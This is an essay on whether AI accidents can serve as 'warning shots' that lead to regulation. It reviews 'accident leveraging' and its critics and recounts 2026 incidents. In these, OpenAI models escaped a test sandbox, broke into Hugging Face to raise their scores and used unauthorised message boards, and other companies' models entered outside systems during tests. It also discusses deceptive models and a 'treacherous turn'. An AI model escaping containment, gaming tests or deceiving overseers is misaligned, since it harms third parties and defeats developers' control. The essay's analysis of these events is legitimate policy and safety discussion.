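In early 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in New Delhi that the head of a leading AI company had said to him in private that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive thought the other likely futures were worse, and that such a disaster would get governments to regulate. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports the remark, and Russell is the only source for it. He did not name the executive or say when they had spoken, so nobody can check the wording or tell whether it was a considered judgement or a moment of gloom. Russell himself does not seem to want governments to wait for a disaster, since he urged them to recognise the risks early and decide how much risk to accept.

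"Chernobyl-scale" is also vague. About 30 people died within months of the reactor accident, while estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. Governments learned something from Chernobyl, but by building fewer reactors afterward they may also have caused many deaths from air pollution.

An executive who thinks every other likely future is worse may hope only that the disaster, if one must come, will be small and early. But the executive resembles a ferry operator more than the inspector. The operator says the best he can expect is for a ship to sink, perhaps one of his own, so that the minister will order every operator's ships to stay in port. Most people would ask why he doesn't keep his own there already. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's answer that each of the main chief executives wants to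 "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. That may explain why the executive keeps building, but not why the executive spoke privately to Russell rather than publicly to governments. Russell said that only Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had publicly expressed the wish to stop.

### How an accident could lead to a ban

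*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how such a disaster might help. They suggest that humanity might survive AI through a "cultural plateau", in which people ban research that would make AI extremely powerful. They see three obstacles to such a ban: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, AI is very useful, and the companies and countries developing it are in a race that none can safely leave. To illustrate the first obstacle, they quote Amodei, who said in a 2024 interview that industries had deferred to the state in the world wars because people understood there was an emergency. With AI, he said, there was only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

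An accident might remove the first obstacle by convincing people of the danger. It might also help with the race by providing a Schelling point, an option so obvious that people can settle on it with little negotiation. For example, if an AI system did great damage by copying itself onto other people's computers, many governments might independently see that they should ban systems that can do this. The second obstacle would remain, because an accident would not make AI less useful.

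Whether an accident leads to a ban depends partly on its size. Cappelen and colleagues think a tiny accident is unlikely to persuade anyone, while the survivors of one that killed half of humanity would surely agree to a ban. But larger accidents are also less likely. Suppose an accident that kills ten people has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of leading to a ban. For an accident that kills 10,000, suppose those chances are 5% and 40%. The small accident then adds half a percentage point to the chance of a ban, and the large one adds two. With these invented figures, most of the chance of a ban comes from an accident that would be terrible and will probably never happen.

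For an accident to serve as a warning, an AI system must also clearly have caused it, and there must be no easy way to prevent a repeat by adjusting the system. People will be tempted to blame human error, or to think that engineers can remove whatever feature went wrong. In the ferry case, an inquiry might correctly blame the captain, or find one bad weld and tell the operator to repair it, while the fleet stays in service.

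Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that accidents usually lead to bans. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and road accidents more than a million, yet nobody has banned cars. They also set a very high standard, because they are looking for a ban that would last thousands of years, and no accident has shaped a technology for that long. But a 20-year ban could be worth having if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

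Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means working to raise the chance that an accident or near accident, once it has happened, leads to a ban. Because preventing accidents may make a ban less likely, they advise people who hope for a ban to look for safety research other than accident prevention.

### Accidents or unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred read this as a proposal to allow accidents as well as to use them, and they doubt that it is permissible. They argue that the strategy would make serious harm considerably more likely for a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They call it "closer on the spectrum to engaging in terrorist activities" than their own proposal, and object that the original paper offers no moral argument for it.

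They also doubt that leveraging would work. If an AI system killed a few people, those who profit from AI could blame the deaths on a technical glitch and say they had fixed it. If a system nearly killed everyone, it might be too late to rein in the technology. Their biggest worry is that there may be no serious accident to leverage before the final one. A dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, which philosophers call a "treacherous turn".

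Their alternative is to use the anger of people who lose their jobs to AI. Unions can reach far more people than AI safety groups can, and companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. But Sterri and Skjelbred think the job losses would have to come quickly. If they come slowly, some workers find other jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for not having learned new skills. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write, so in the short run they are willing to support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

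Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan is ethically dubious, but consider it better than leveraging accidents because people generally accept automation. A firm may replace workers with machines if that is profitable and it gives them proper notice, and almost everyone may benefit in the long run. That defence works for the firm, which would be just as pleased if every worker it dismissed found a better job the next day. But Sterri and Skjelbred's plan would then fail, because it depends on the workers suffering, much as the inspector's depends on passengers drowning when only deaths will persuade the minister. Losing a job is far less bad than drowning, so their plan may still be easier to justify than hers. But the acceptability of ordinary automation doesn't justify a campaigner in opposing unemployment benefits so that people will be angrier.

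Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to their critics, question whether unrest would lead to a lasting ban. They know of no good example of workers getting a kind of automation permanently banned. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in 19th-century England, failed. New Jersey does still forbid drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that the three trace to worries about automation. They also argue that angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy, and that faster automation might make a ban harder because the more people depend on AI, the harder it is to give up.

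### Whether leveraging means allowing

On the moral charge, Cappelen and colleagues reply that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They only want people to work harder to turn an accident into policy after it happens. In a footnote, they also deny that the proposal supports allowing accidents. In a broad sense, anyone who does less than the utmost to prevent an accident allows it, but by that standard everyone allows accidents all the time. They prefer a narrower sense, in which the standard case is a person who is ordinarily expected to help and knows that she could have prevented the accident. They say that leveraging does not support allowing accidents in this sense, "even if it raises the probability of accidents".

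The inspector who leaves the order unsigned fits their narrow sense exactly. It doesn't cover an inspector who signs every order she should but keeps a draft grounding order in case a ferry sinks anyway. If leveraging means only keeping such a draft, it is hard to object to.

Their advice on regulation is harder to defend. In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues compare a licensing system, in which a company must satisfy the authorities before releasing a product, with a liability system, in which it may release the product but must pay for any damage. They suggest that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability, which is "less likely to prevent accidents in the first place". Suppose a minister chooses liability for that reason. The public expects her protection, and she knows that licensing would have prevented some accidents, though she can't say which.

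If allowing an accident requires knowing about that particular accident, the minister who chooses liability allows none. But neither does a minister who cuts ship inspections in the hope that a sinking will build support for a better system, and he acts much like the inspector. If knowing that some accidents will happen is enough, the minister who chooses liability does allow accidents, and leveraging can support allowing them. So the narrow sense of "allowing" either leaves out cases that matter morally or doesn't answer the objection to the proposal.

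Cappelen and colleagues could drop this reason for preferring liability, since there are better ones. Companies that expect to pay damages have a reason to be careful, and a trial can establish in public what caused an accident. A minister could choose liability on those grounds without counting on anyone's death.

A campaigner can also gain most of the benefit of leveraging without letting accidents become more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious accident and a 20% chance that such an accident leads to a ban. Preparation, such as drafting the law in advance, would double the second figure. Better prevention would lower the first to 8%. The chance of a ban caused by an accident is then:

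| | Without better prevention | With better prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Without preparation | 2% | 1.6% |
| With preparation | 4% | 3.2% |

Someone who works to prevent accidents and also prepares to use any that happen does much better than someone who does neither. But the better prepared people are to use an accident, the more tempting it is to let one happen, because preventing it does more to reduce the chance of a ban. Better prevention lowers that chance by 0.4 percentage points without preparation and by 0.8 with it. It would be sensible for people who prepare to leave decisions about prevention to others, as transplant surgeons leave it to another doctor to certify the donor's death.

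### Whether people would recognise the warning

What preparation can achieve depends on how people interpret an accident when it happens. Holly Elmore's three conditions for an effective warning shot may be hard to meet: people must already know what the event would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

In her example, an AI system that runs intensive care machines kills several thousand patients because it decides that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with a different explanation at each. Even after investigators identify the cause, some commentators discuss only whether hospitals should have kept such patients alive. The next time people hear that AI may have killed someone, they worry less.

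Elmore thinks specialists have already wasted warnings in this way. By her account, people in AI safety used to agree that they should stop everything if they caught a model deceiving its developers about its goals. When researchers observed something of the kind in an experiment with an Anthropic model, the experts argued over whether it was the behaviour they had been waiting for, and the opportunity to act passed. This is a difficulty for her first condition, since these experts were as well prepared as anyone. They knew that deception would be alarming, but that was not enough because they had not agreed beforehand on what would count as deception.

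In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people may learn the wrong lesson from a disaster even if everyone knows that AI caused it. They reason that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attack that people could stop, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Backlash could follow if, for example, a terrorist tricked such a system into helping him create a deadly virus. AI companies might call for faster work on pandemic defences, but also say that the system had been too stupid to notice the trick and needed to be more intelligent.

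Some people on internet forums have made more hopeful arguments from the same point, that a weak system may be capable enough to attempt something frightening but not capable enough to succeed. Suppose 1,000 AI systems secretly want to seize power and each would need ten years to prepare. Their estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Most will be roughly right, but the first to act will be the one with the lowest estimate, typically about three and a half years, and it will probably fail publicly. The same effect leads the most optimistic of ten inspectors to let a ferry sink, but here it benefits humanity.

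The argument is good, but it depends on there being many such systems and on their mistakes being independent. With only three systems, the lowest estimate would typically be above eight years, and 1,000 copies of one model might all make the same estimate. The argument also assumes that people would understand what the failed attempt meant, which Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

### The break-ins of 2026

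In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the models tried to cheat. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that they escaped their isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced it publicly on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. According to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026), OpenAI revealed in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards, and called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot"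 to the world.

Other companies had similar incidents. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported. Nobody reported deaths from these incidents.

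People recognised the Hugging Face break-in much faster than Elmore's hospital story would suggest. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Booth wrote that many had called it a warning shot, and that observers considered it the first real case of an AI system escaping its developers' control, which researchers had long feared. But people could identify the cause quickly only because OpenAI admitted it, which no law required the company to do.

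They also did not all treat the break-in as a problem with weak AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Yudkowsky and Soares feared that people would not make this inference, but Hobbhahn tests AI for deception and was more likely than most people to make it.

Experts disagreed about whether there was an easy fix. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who used to audit safety at nuclear plants, pointed out that those plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI had left its models connected to a service for downloading software. This suggests that the company could have prevented the break-in with ordinary care. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Both may be right, since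 better isolation could have stopped this escape without stopping the next one. But someone who wanted to continue as before could cite Khlaaf, promise better isolation and say the problem was solved.

Sterri and Skjelbred's fear that there would be no warning now looks too pessimistic about AI in general. But these models cheated on a test without much subtlety. A system that deliberately hid its aims might still give no warning.

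### What followed

People were calling for regulation within a day of OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen a safety law that the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

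On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe what followed. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a model. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Anthropic had also slowed down slightly on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

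Governments responded more weakly. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) had described a consensus on federal regulation as "almost unimaginable this year", and none has emerged. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

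Three states have laws on the most advanced AI models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but none of these laws can be a response to the break-ins. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025. The governor of Illinois signed the third on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

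A California measure on chatbots is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. The death of one named person, involving a product that people already used, gave legislators a specific harm to address. But rules for chatbots would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, so even a successful response to one danger from AI may not reduce another.

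### Panic and self-interest

Some people in Washington doubted that the companies were passing on a warning in good faith. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes officials and legislators who had lost patience with company heads for promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna objected that chief executives like Altman were telling the world to accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits, and said that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe.

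Self-interest doesn't easily explain why Amodei would invite the government to block his own company's models, though Sacks has a point about costs, and a company can benefit from a rule it sincerely believes in. The way the companies reported accidents gave critics a better reason for distrust. At the White House gathering in late September, Amodei didn't mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies as soon as it finished its reviews.

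This is the credibility problem that Sterri and Skjelbred described, in which people who did nothing to prevent an accident can't easily use it to argue for safety. The companies were in an even weaker position because their own systems had caused the accidents. A company in that position may be right that stricter rules are needed, but policymakers will wonder why it wasn't more careful.

### How much the accidents contributed

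The employees' letter and OpenAI's request to California came before September, so Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month can't explain either of them. Coxon, a researcher, resigned warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. OpenAI's request is the best evidence that the break-in changed something, because the company reversed its position on a law five weeks after admitting that its own models were to blame. But there is a less flattering explanation for the reversal. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, has accused OpenAI of offering vague proposals while wanting to stop states from regulating.

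It is less clear whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted the letter, which appeared a week later. Organisers would have found it hard to collect 1,134 signatures from rival companies in a week unless many employees were already worried. From September onwards, nobody can separate the causes. Amodei's call came after the break-ins and in the same month as Coxon's resignation, which may itself have been partly a reaction to the break-ins. By late November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models, which was another reason for alarm.

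Earlier campaigning also contributed to the response. OpenAI could ask California to strengthen its law only because campaigners and legislators had already got one passed, and people could call the break-in a loss of control because researchers had spent years explaining what that meant. It may be impossible to divide credit for the response between the accidents and the campaigning, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. In the table above, too, preparation has no effect by itself but doubles the effect of an accident.

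Coxon's resignation is harder to reconcile with the view that only disasters work. It harmed nobody and was in effect a warning from someone who knew the industry and gave up his job to deliver it. The inspector might get more attention by resigning publicly than by writing to the minister again, but she would lose her power to detain ships.

### Reaction without deaths

The break-ins killed no one, but they drew attention in the second half of 2026 and led within five months to a lawsuit, a change of position by OpenAI and probably some of the pressure for the September accord. This counts against premise 4, that nothing less harmful would do as well, at least where the aim is to get people's attention. The attack did harm Hugging Face, but in terms of lives it was a near miss. People also described it as something that almost became a disaster, which Dillon's research suggests is the most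 effective way to describe a near miss. Booth noted that the consequences could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid.

Attention to AI's risks has not yet led Congress to act, so someone could still argue that deaths are necessary. But it is early. Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir poisonings and about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Its inaction also doesn't show that deaths would have changed its mind. The White House has shown little interest in regulation, as Rao (2026) noted in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, and some legislators distrust the companies that are asking for it. Deaths might overcome both obstacles, or legislators might spend a year arguing about whom to blame.

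Repeated incidents could also weaken the effect. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, it won't be news. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the break-in felt like a big warning shot when seen from outside the company, but that inside it "related incidents have been happening for a while". By October officials seemed angrier about how late Anthropic had reported its incidents than about the incidents themselves.

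Existing laws make it harder to learn from accidents that kill nobody. Booth explains that California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. A company whose model breaks into another firm and hurts nobody can therefore usually decide whether to disclose it, at least currently. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold. Bores says that the New York legislature had passed a version of its law that would have covered the break-in, but that the governor weakened the bill after companies lobbied against it. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn also defined a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust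 but Verify* that how California applies its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.
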